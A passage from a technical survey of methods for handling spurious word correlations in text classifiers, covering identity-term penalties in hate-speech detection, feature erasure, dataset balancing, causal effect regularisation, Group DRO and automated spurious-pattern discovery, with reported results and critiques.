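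Their alternative measures how much a term contributes to the score for hate and penalises BERT for that contribution during training. The importance of a word w is

φ(w) = average of [score with w − score with w masked],

where the average is over different neighbouring words, which a language model supplies. Training then minimises

classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum covers the group terms in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the neighbouring words vary, φ(w) mostly captures what the term contributes in any context. BERT can still learn that "blacks" is hateful in combination with certain other words. Removal makes that impossible.

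Kennedy and colleagues tested for false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the group terms, assuming none was hateful. On Gab posts, they measured precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). Their F1 is for the hateful class only, so it isn't comparable with macro F1.

| Model trained on Gab | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on news articles |
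|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group terms removed | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Importance lowered, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Importance lowered, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Removal reduced false alarms on the news articles by 12 points but made the model miss more hate on Gab. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms on the articles by as much and caught nine more of every 100 hateful posts than removal did. But recall varied widely between the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for removal and 3.8 for the stronger penalty, so the results of individual runs probably overlapped. The stronger penalty also had lower precision on Gab, where it must have caused more false alarms than removal did.

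A simpler version of the penalty masks the term but leaves the neighbouring words unchanged, so it also penalizes the model for using combinations of words. On Gab, the model trained with this version had similar recall (69.7%) but a precision of only 60.6%.

The stronger penalty's advantage over removal was smaller on Stormfront. F1 was about 55% for every version of BERT except the one with the simpler penalty, which scored 54%. Accuracy on the news articles was 92.3% for uncorrected BERT, 92.5% with removal and 95.4% with the stronger penalty.

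Kennedy and colleagues also tested the models across platforms. When they trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, F1 fell from 42.8% to 39.1% with removal and to 39.2% with the stronger penalty, so the advantage disappeared. In the other direction, removal raised F1 from 53.8% to 55.3% and the stronger penalty raised it to 56.8%, but the uncorrected model's score varied between runs by more than these gains. Ramponi and Tonelli found a loss from removal in both directions. Their result from Stormfront to Gab may differ because they left the identity terms in the test posts.

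Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the main experiments with the original code. On Gab, the weaker penalty again gave a recall about ten points higher than removal (66.2% against 56.0%), but it raised many more false alarms on news articles (74.6% accuracy against 84.4%). On Stormfront, the stronger penalty did not reduce false alarms. They list the recall result among the claims they could not confirm and the Stormfront result among those they could, although their tables suggest the reverse.

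On a new set of tweets, the penalty raised F1 from 51.6% to 66.4%, while removal lowered it slightly. No gain on the other datasets was that large, so the result needs another replication before anyone relies on it.

### Explanation-based methods since 2025

Toxicity classifiers still use identity terms as evidence of toxicity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes models that penalise neutral and even anti-racist posts because they contain these terms.

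*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct successor to Kennedy and colleagues' experiment. It compared many ways of measuring a word's importance, and used each one during training to penalise the classifier for relying on identity terms. The most consistent benefit was a smaller gap between groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier missed.

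With one such measure, the gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points for BERT, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The gap in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each kind of gap, so these figures may come from different models. A gap can also shrink because the classifier has become worse for the group it used to serve better.

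They found that penalising only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", reduced gender bias about as well as penalising a list of 222 words for each gender, which is encouraging for anyone with an incomplete word list. Deleting only some of the words, by contrast, can make a model rely more on those that remain. The penalty may spread more easily to unlisted words because BERT represents related words similarly.

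Other researchers direct the model towards genuine words. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT to give more attention to the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for calling a post hateful or offensive. They report three AUCs, each for a different comparison between toxic and harmless posts:

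| Posts compared | Ordinary BERT | Trained on highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts that mention a group, harmless posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.835 |
| Harmless posts that mention a group, toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| Toxic and harmless posts that both mention a group | 0.762 | 0.714 |

The first row indicates that the model became better at detecting abuse of identity groups, and the second row indicates that false alarms changed little. But the model became worse at distinguishing toxic from harmless posts when both mentioned a group, which is the comparison where identity terms are least useful.

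*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that uses words experts had marked as morally significant in Brazilian Portuguese comments. The method raised macro F1 by 0.8 points and left fairness roughly unchanged.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, combined highlighted words with a second network that predicts the targeted group from the classifier's internal representation. The classifier is trained to make this prediction harder. Increasing the pressure to hide the group made explanation quality more equal across groups but lowered macro F1 somewhat. Talukdar and colleagues suggest that hiding the group can also suppress information the classifier needs. Deleting identity terms involves the same trade-off.

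### Hate speech that false positive rates don't count

False positives matter to the people in a group because they often mention the group when they write about their own lives. But the false positive rate leaves out the majority subgroup, which here means hateful posts attacking the same people.

The break-even formula shows that accuracy can rise even when a classifier misses many more hateful posts. Suppose that 80% of the posts mentioning a group are harmless, and that masking lowers the false positive rate by 11.8 points, the average reduction across platforms. Accuracy on these posts would still rise if the classifier missed an extra 40 of every 100 hateful ones, because 0.8 × 11.8 is more than 0.2 × 40. Ramponi and Tonelli's results don't suggest a loss that large, but they don't report recall on hateful posts with identity tokens, which is needed to measure it. Khani and Liang measured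 both kinds of error in their 34-group comparison.

Checking both false positives and missed hate speech also matters for language models that classify posts from a prompt. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four of these models on 325 hateful sentence templates, each filled with the names of seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracies on hateful and harmless posts) above 95% on the full test. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Comparing only false positives on identical harmless sentences would have shown few differences between groups.

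Hy4's stated reasons suggest why it missed hate against women in 30 templates. For 22 of them, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

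## Deleting words that do affect the label

Some words, such as the names of groups in hate speech, can mislead a classifier and still be needed for the correct label. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts "I hate women" with "I hate oranges", which isn't hate speech. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that many of the features language researchers call spurious are of this kind. Deleting them removes information the correct label depends on, unlike deleting a director's name.

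### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues describe a word by two probabilities. Necessity is the chance that replacing the word changes the label. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with another label produces the label the word signals. Cheng and colleagues later used these probabilities to rank words for deletion.

The replacement must be a different word that fits the sentence. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive whichever director we name, and adding Spielberg's name to a negative review doesn't make it positive, so the name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label.

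In natural language inference, the word "not" can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" paired with "The differential will not grow". These sentences contradict each other only because of "not", but adding "not" to most pairs doesn't make them contradictions.

Both probabilities are averages over many texts, and individual texts can be exceptions. A film title is usually irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

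To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. Necessity was 0.8 for negation words and 0.7 for lexical overlap, where the second sentence mostly repeats words from the first. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly far from zero.

A necessary word can still correlate with the label more strongly than it should. "Not" correlates with contradiction partly because of what it means and partly because crowdworkers overused negation when writing contradictions. Deleting the word removes the part of the correlation that comes from its meaning along with the part that comes from overuse.

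Deleting a word needed to determine the label can lower accuracy on both groups, whereas deleting a director's name helps one group at the expense of the other. Suppose "not" signals a negative review, so "not good" belongs to the majority and "not bad" to the minority. A neural network that has learned how "not" combines with adjectives labels both correctly. Without "not", the input is just "good" or "bad", and the network gets both wrong.

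### Erasing features from a model's representation

Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for language inference. To create a feature that could not affect the label, they added or deleted "!!" at the end of the second sentence until a quarter of the pairs had it and 90% of those pairs were neutral, meaning neither entailment nor contradiction. By the same estimate as above, "!!" has a necessity of zero.

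They then erased features from the model without changing the text. The model, RoBERTa, turns each pair of sentences into a list of 1,024 numbers. The erasure method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the feature from these numbers, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats.

Erasing "!!" hardly affected accuracy on the inference task. Lexical overlap took about 300 rounds to erase, and when it disappeared, accuracy dropped sharply on the minority group (high-overlap pairs that are not entailments). Accuracy over all pairs fell less. When erasing negation words, accuracy stayed much higher than it had for overlap, then dropped suddenly late in the process.

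Joshi and colleagues argue that a necessary feature combines with other features, as in "not good", and that erasing it destroys these combinations. I find this plausible for overlap, but the method also damages the representation more generally. If each round removes one direction, 300 rounds remove almost a third of the representation. This damage could account for most of the late drop for negation.

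In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. They ran the same test with "!!" and found no large difference between groups.

This is probably because the two groups of pairs require different knowledge. To recognise an entailment with high overlap, the model may only need to know a synonym, such as "entire" for "whole". With low overlap, it may have to know that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

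Low accuracy on a minority group doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the spurious feature, since the minority texts may be harder. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of the high-overlap, non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set with more difficult grammar.

The same caution applies to tests that remove a feature and measure how the model's output changes. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searches MultiNLI for spurious features and tests each one this way. Removing lexical overlap had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. But if overlap is necessary, removing it often changes the correct label, so a perfect model's output would change too.

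### The dispute over what counts as spurious

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) found three definitions of "spurious correlation" in language research. Some researchers, including Wang and Culotta, use the term for a correlation that exists for no good reason. Others use it for one that fails to hold in new contexts. The broadest definition covers every correlation between a single word and a label.

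That broad definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They point out that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so someone who understands English would never judge a review by that word alone. In their ideal dataset, each label is equally likely whichever word we look at. They concede that using "amazing" helps to classify film reviews accurately, but they argue that such accuracy is weak evidence that a machine understands language.

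Gardner and colleagues model real datasets as balanced ones that somebody has filtered. If the filter rejects a negative text containing the word with probability r, the share of positive texts among those that remain is

1 / (2 − r).

The "spielberg" texts are 92% positive, which would correspond to an r of about 0.91. Collecting more data through the same filter makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

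They also give a test for deciding which words are out of balance. For two equally common labels and a word that occurs n times, the test statistic is

z = (share of positive texts − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues' strict threshold is a z of about 5. A word that occurs in 100 examples then counts as spurious if at least about 75% of them are positive, but a word that occurs in 10,000 examples needs only 52.5%. In a large inference dataset, the test picks out even "for" and "there". Models respond to such words. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model one word at a time, its predicted probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher with the words most correlated with that label than with the least correlated ones.

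Deleting every word that fits this definition would remove most of what a classifier needs. Gardner and colleagues suggest better-balanced data instead.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can work either. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from this dataset. They also think some correlations are worth keeping as defaults for when the context is missing, such as people usually being happy to receive a gift. The director's name in the toy review of a talky film was such a default.

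In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) questions whether all word correlations should be treated the same way. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive restaurant reviews. We can easily imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hardly one who uses "amazing" to mean something bad. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

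Eisenstein then shows that neither property implies the other. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label, although changing either word can reverse it. Almost every word in real data correlates with the label at least a little, so finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. I think this is the stronger position for choosing which words to delete, because it at least separates "spielberg" from "wonderful".

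A correlation can be reliable even without a causal link. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Neither affects the other, but the correlation is stable enough to be useful.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to bring real data closer to Gardner and colleagues' ideal. In one inference dataset, 2,368 training pairs with "nobody" were contradictions and only 13 were not. Serrano and colleagues gave more weight to rare cases like those 13, for thousands of words at once. Models trained on the reweighted data relied on the words somewhat less, but were still clearly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label. In the reweighted data, word pairs were also more strongly correlated with labels than before, so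 the models could rely on combinations of the same words instead.

### Deleting ratings from film reviews

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, measured how removing a useful word from BERT's input affects each group. Their clearest example is the numerical rating, such as "8/10", that some people include in IMDB film reviews. When the rest of a review is ambiguous, the rating may be the best evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but researchers often treat ratings as spurious. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) notes that changing a rating often flips the predicted label.

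Bansal and Sharma kept only reviews rated high (7, 8 or 9) or low (2, 3 or 4) and replaced the number with a marker that showed only whether the rating was high or low. They trained BERT on 1,354 reviews, with and without the marker. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Reviews | With marker | Marker removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, low rating (majority) | 98.53 | 81.96 |
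| Positive, high rating (majority) | 99.87 | 76.73 |
| Negative, high rating (minority) | 5.82 | 79.37 |
| Positive, low rating (minority) | 20.78 | 69.26 |
| Overall | 88.98 | 78.71 |
| Average of the four groups | 56.25 | 76.83 |

With the marker, BERT classified 94% of negative reviews with a high rating as positive, so it made little use of the text. Without the marker, accuracy was between 69% and 82% in all four groups.

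Overall accuracy still fell by ten points because the minority share of the test reviews was below the break-even share. Deletion lowered mean accuracy across the two majority groups from 99.2% to 79.3% and raised it across the two minority groups from 13.3% to 74.3%. The break-even share is therefore 19.9 / (19.9 + 61.0), or about 25%. The overall accuracy of 88.98% before deletion implies that the minority made up only about 12% of the test reviews. On a website where more than a quarter of ratings contradicted the label, the classifier without the marker would have higher overall accuracy.

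The loss would probably be smaller with more training data. BERT was trained on few reviews and at most the first 256 tokens of each, which limited how much it could learn from the text. The loss from deletion also shrank as the training set grew in Khani and Liang's digit experiment.

Ratings are an unusual case for two reasons. IMDB's labels come from the star score each reviewer gave the film, so a rating in the text often repeats the label. Bansal and Sharma also seem to have looked only at the number before the slash, which would make "4/5" count as low. Some of the positive reviews with a "low" rating may therefore have had a good one.

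### Deleting "kill" from news comments

For toxicity, Bansal and Sharma used Civil Comments, a dataset of nearly two million comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (2019) to test classifiers for bias against social groups. About 450,000 of the comments also have labels for the groups they mention. A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments come from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and up to ten people labelled most of them. Researchers still use the dataset, for example to test prompted language models in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026).

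Bansal and Sharma deleted the word "kill", which occurs in about 3% of the comments:

| Comments | With "kill" in the input | "Kill" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, contain "kill" (majority) | 96.72 | 90.15 |
| Non-toxic, contain "kill" (minority) | 5.80 | 15.22 |
| Toxic, without "kill" | 81.72 | 83.10 |
| Non-toxic, without "kill" | 76.72 | 75.63 |
| Overall | 79.38 | 78.40 |
| Average of the four groups | 65.24 | 66.02 |

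Accuracy rose 74 points on negative reviews with a high rating, but only 9 points on harmless comments containing "kill". BERT still classified 85% of those comments as toxic after the word was deleted.

The effects differ because of the words that remain after deletion. A film rating can contradict the rest of the review, so removing it makes the classifier rely on the remaining text. A comment with "kill" usually contains other words about violence, terrorism or war, which have much the same correlation with toxicity.

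Bansal and Sharma's selection of comments made this problem worse. To strengthen the correlation, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether each comment was toxic, then kept every comment with "kill" that it classified as toxic but only 5% of the others. Most of the remaining harmless comments were therefore ones it had misclassified as toxic, and a new classifier without "kill" is likely to make the same mistake. A random sample of news comments would probably have shown a larger gain.

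The group of harmless comments with "kill" is also small. The percentages are consistent with 46 harmless and 203 toxic comments containing the word, so the gain is about four comments per run. By the break-even formula, deletion would have improved accuracy on comments with "kill" only if more than 41% of them had been harmless, but the actual share was about 18%.

### A word with a known effect

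Nobody knows exactly how much a rating or the word "kill" affects the label. Bansal and Sharma therefore also attached an artificial word to Civil Comments texts and changed the labels to give it a known effect. With the old label and the word's presence both coded as 0 or 1, the new label is 1 with probability

(1 − τ) × old label + τ × word,

where τ is the treatment effect of the word. In the main comparison, τ was 0.5. If the old label and the word agree, the label stays as it is, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides.

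Deleting this word lowered overall accuracy from 87.77% to 82.80%, as expected for a word that affects the label. But it raised average group accuracy from 51.00% to 61.23%.

A rise in average group accuracy after deletion is not evidence that the deleted word was spurious. This measure in effect scores the classifier on a dataset in which the word meets Gardner and colleagues' condition, meaning that it predicts nothing by itself. A model that relies heavily on the word will do badly on such a dataset, whether the word is spurious or genuine.

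### Matching the word's effect

Bansal and Sharma's own method keeps the word and tries to give it the right amount of influence. In its simplest form, training minimises

classification loss + λ × [f(rest, 1) − f(rest, 0) − τ]²,

where f(rest, 1) is the classifier's output for a text with the word, f(rest, 0) is its output for the same text without it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting τ to zero tells the classifier to ignore the word, much as deletion does. Otherwise, τ is an estimate of the word's real effect.

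Wang and Culotta estimated such effects from matched sentences. Bansal and Sharma start from a trained model g and correct its errors:

τ = average of [g(rest, 1) − g(rest, 0)] + average of [α × (label − g(text))].

The first average is the effect the model has learned, which is too large if the model over-relies on the word. The second average corrects this estimate using the model's errors. The weight α is positive for texts with the word and negative for texts without it, and it is largest in magnitude where the word's presence or absence is surprising. If g wrongly predicts that a scathing review is positive because of a high rating, the error is negative and has a large weight, so it lowers the estimate.

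A standard choice for α is one divided by the propensity score, which Paul used for matching. With this choice, a text that had only a 1% chance of containing the word counts a hundred times, so a few such texts can dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to predict α directly, which is known as Riesz estimation.

The test of the Riesz estimate used the artificial word, whose true effect was 50 points. In the hardest setting, the word went against the separate classifier's guess in only 1% of texts. With BERT, the Riesz estimate was off by 1.4 points, compared with 20.4 for the uncorrected model and 47.3 for propensity scores. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the errors were 15.6, 17.0 and 61.9 points respectively, so the Riesz estimate was hardly better than no correction.

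Roughly 88% of film reviews with a high rating are positive, compared with 12% of those with a low rating, a raw difference of about 76 points. BERT had learned an effect of 71.9 points, and the corrected estimate was 52.5 points.

In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma impose τ through extra training texts instead of the penalty. They take a review with a low rating and give it a high one. A positive review stays positive, and a negative one becomes positive with probability

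τ / (share of negative reviews among those with a low rating).

For film ratings, this is 0.525 / 0.88, or about 60%. The share of positive labels among these reviews then rises from 12% to about 64%, which matches the estimated effect. The weakness is that the new labels are random, so a scathing review is as likely to become positive as an ambiguous one, although a rating should matter much more when the review is ambiguous. The new texts also count only a tenth as much as the real ones, which may be why the method changes BERT's behaviour so little.

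| Method | Ratings, overall | Ratings, average group | "Kill", overall | "Kill", average group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.98 | 56.25 | 79.38 | 65.24 |
| Word removed | 78.71 | 76.83 | 78.40 | 66.02 |
| Effect matched to the estimate | 89.38 | 63.36 | 79.66 | 66.25 |
| Effect set to zero | 89.33 | 68.00 | 78.87 | 65.88 |
| Subsampling | 77.51 | 74.18 | 77.25 | 67.52 |
| Group DRO | 82.25 | 73.40 | 73.22 | 67.11 |

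On film ratings, Bansal and Sharma's method of matching the estimated effect raised average group accuracy by seven points, with some gain for the minority and no loss of overall accuracy. Plain deletion (76.83%), subsampling and Group DRO all had higher average group accuracy, so the paper's table caption is wrong to say that the method scored highest on this dataset.

The film review results also don't show that the size of τ has to be right. Setting the effect to zero gave nearly the same overall accuracy and a higher group average. Using the less reliable propensity estimate gave 88.81% overall and raised the group average further, to 71.21%. On the "kill" comments, the estimated effect did better than zero on both measures, but by less than a point.

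Even when a word affects the label, a classifier perhaps should not learn that effect. Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raises the chance of a toxic label in Civil Comments by 22 points and "racist" by 15, whereas "guys" has almost no effect. They suspect that annotators were biased against comments that mention gay people, although insults such as "that's so gay" could explain part of the effect. A classifier that matched the estimate would also learn any such bias. For words like this, they suggest setting the effect to zero, but a person must again decide which effects are legitimate.

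*Causal Effect Regularization*, a follow-up by Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), addresses errors in the estimates. For a simple linear classifier, they put a penalty of 1/|τ| on each feature's coefficient, where τ is the feature's estimated effect, so a feature with an effect of 0.05 gets ten times the penalty of one with an effect of 0.5. They prove that in this setting the method finds the right classifier as long as the estimates rank the features correctly, even if the values are wrong. A deletion list, by contrast, needs a cut-off, and a genuine word on the wrong side of it is removed completely.

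### Changing the weight of the groups

Subsampling and Group DRO leave the word in the text and change how much each group counts in training. Bansal and Sharma's subsampling discards majority examples, as Wang and Culotta's downsampling baseline did. With a minority share of 12%, subsampling leaves only about 300 of the 1,354 film reviews. Deletion keeps every review, which may be why it did better than subsampling on both measures for the film reviews.

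Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps all the examples but minimises

the largest of the groups' average losses.

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

Group DRO initially failed with large neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT could fit nearly every MultiNLI training pair in every group, so no group had a high loss to reduce. Worst-group accuracy on test pairs was 66.4%, less than a percentage point higher than with standard training. When they stopped training early, before BERT had memorised the pairs, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with Group DRO and 66.0% with standard training. Overall accuracy was 81.4% with Group DRO and 82.8% with standard training.

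That loss is small compared with the 12-point gain on the worst group, and the negation words stay in the text for the pairs whose labels depend on them. Joshi and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. After Group DRO, negation was as easy to detect in RoBERTa's representation as after standard training, while the irrelevant "!!" had become much harder to detect.

How Group DRO compares with deletion depends on the word. For film ratings, Group DRO lost less overall accuracy than deletion but also gained less for the groups on average. For "kill", it raised accuracy on harmless comments containing the word to 44.93%, three times the accuracy with deletion. Giving those comments more weight affects what the classifier learns from all their words, including the other violent words that deletion leaves in place. But accuracy on toxic comments with "kill" fell from 96.72% to 71.92%,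 and overall accuracy fell by six points.

More recent work reports similar results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that Group DRO noticeably raised average group accuracy on most datasets, though in one case it lowered accuracy on the majority. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to worst-group training that discourages the classifier from using differences between groups with the same label. On celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 89.0% with Group DRO to 91.4%, and overall accuracy from 91.4% to 92.7%.

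However, group DRO is hard to apply to a long list of words. With two labels, one word makes four groups, but ten words make 2,048, most of which would contain few or no training texts. Deleting words or penalizing each one separately avoids this problem.

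## Flagging words by how a trained language model uses them

Wang and Culotta's word classifier was trained on words that people had labelled, and Group DRO needs someone to name the words that define its groups. Two later methods start with a trained document classifier and look for the words or patterns that its predictions depend on. This excludes words that correlate with the label but that the classifier ignores. The remaining words still include genuine ones like "terrific", which the classifier should depend on, so both methods need further steps to separate genuine words from spurious ones.

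### Comparing datasets and swapping words

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, rank words by attention. BERT condenses each text into one list of numbers, from which its last layer predicts the label, and attention scores determine how much each word contributes to that list. They multiply a word's attention score by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label is negative, and average over all texts. After normalising the averages, they compute

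importance = log(normalised average) − λ / log(1 + count).

The second term penalises rare words, which can get a high average by accident. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for a word that occurs 100 times. Words that signal opposite labels have averages of opposite sign, and a negative number has no logarithm, so the code presumably ranks the words for each label separately. The top 50 words at λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%, although the paper describes the method as fairly insensitive to λ.

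Next, they apply the same classifier to a second dataset, rescale both sets of importance scores to a 0–1 range, and subtract one set from the other. "Spielberg" should matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, while "terrible" should matter in both. The comparison fails for words like "delicious", which is a genuine sign of sentiment but rare in film reviews.

To find spurious words, the method replaces each remaining candidate with similar words and measures how much the classifier's accuracy changes. For example, it replaces "Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott". If the classifier has learned what "delicious" means, a synonym should make little difference, so a large change counts as evidence that the word is spurious. In one review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. However, the awkward wording of "keep loaf I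 made fresh" may have caused some of the change.

The replacement here is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, so a different prediction is a mistake. A large effect therefore means the opposite of what it means in Wang and Culotta's matching, which compared human labels instead of a classifier's predictions.

### How many flagged words are spurious

Three crowdworkers judged each flagged word by reading sample sentences and saying whether the word determined the sentiment. The table shows the share of the top 50 words after each step that they considered spurious.

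| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After swapping words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For films, nearly all of the improvement comes from swapping words. Two-thirds of the words on the final list are still genuine, so deleting them all without a human check would remove a lot of real evidence.

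The perfect score for kitchen products is less impressive than it looks, because a random list might also have scored well. Words on the list such as "utensils", "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" clearly don't determine the sentiment, but neither do most words. The paper describes applying a classifier trained on film reviews to the restaurant reviews, so words on the restaurant list such as "burgers" and "bartenders" can't reflect a correlation the classifier learned from restaurant labels.

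A better test used a dataset of surgeons' and physicians' biographies, where the spurious words were known beforehand. Its builders had cut the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians to a tenth so that words like "she" and "mr" would predict the occupation. The method ranked six of 12 such words in its top ten and nine in its top 50.

### What masking the words changed

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues then masked the spurious words in the training texts, the test texts or both. They masked only words that the annotators had confirmed, so these results show what the method achieves with a human check.

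They first trained on one kind of review and tested on another, in six combinations of films, kitchen products and electronics. Masking in training raised accuracy in four of the six, and the average gain across all six was about half a percentage point. The largest gain was from 71.5% to 72.8%, for a classifier trained on kitchen products and tested on films. Masking only the test texts made almost no difference on average.

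The second test used kitchen reviews that contained a spurious word. Accuracy was 99.15% both without masking and with masking in training. On the reviews that the original classifier got wrong, the new one's accuracy was 0.24. This must be a fraction, because 0.24% would require more than 400 errors, and a classifier with 99.15% accuracy makes at most 85 on the 10,000 reviews set aside. Masking therefore corrected about a quarter of the errors, but it must have caused equally many new ones, since total accuracy didn't change. Accuracy on the original errors is a poor measure of improvement because it starts at zero by construction and can only rise.

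The fairness test used the biographies:

| Gendered words | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Masked in test texts | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Masked in training texts | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Masked in both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking in training alone nearly closed the gap, but only because accuracy on women fell by seven points. Masking in both training and testing barely reduced accuracy and left most of the gap. Neither result shows how accuracy changed for female surgeons and male physicians, the minority groups for which the gendered words are misleading. If the test biographies had the same imbalance as the training biographies, nearly all the women in them were physicians.

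### Rules proposed by a language model

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published *UNMASK*, which uses language models and statistical tests where earlier methods used annotators. It looks for patterns of any kind that a short line of code can detect, including single words, combinations of words and text length. The procedure has five stages:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each one as a rule in the programming language Python that returns true or false for any text.
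2. A program merges duplicates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones.
3. A statistical filter keeps rules associated with a label in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. It ranks them by strength of association, by how many texts with the label they cover, and by how often the label is right when the rule applies. The ten best go forward.
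4. A screening test looks at examples where the rule applies but the label is a different one, which is the pattern's minority group. The classifier must predict the associated label more often there than it does when the rule doesn't apply.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

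For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The second stage reduced them to 172, and the third selected ten.

The filter measures association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the rule applies divided by the odds when it doesn't. Contradictions make up 53% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word. If the three labels are equally common, the reported coverage implies that contradictions make up about 28% of the other pairs. The odds of contradiction are then 1.13 and 0.40, a ratio of about 2.8, which is close to the reported 2.86.

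Each edit must pass two checks. A program checks that the rule no longer applies, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without knowing the intended label. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept their label. But a rule can stop applying while the pattern remains. In one example, GPT-4o changed "no one knows this construction style" to "this construction style is unknown" and also used "cannot". The negation rule matches "no", "not" and "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed even though the sentence was as negative as before.

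### Which patterns the classifiers used

BERT used nine of the ten inference patterns, and RoBERTa used six. Both used three versions of word overlap, negation in the second sentence, absolute words like "never" in only one of the sentences, and a second sentence much longer than the first. The three patterns that only BERT used were narrower signs of contradiction, such as "and" or "but" in the first sentence together with "never" or "always" in the second.

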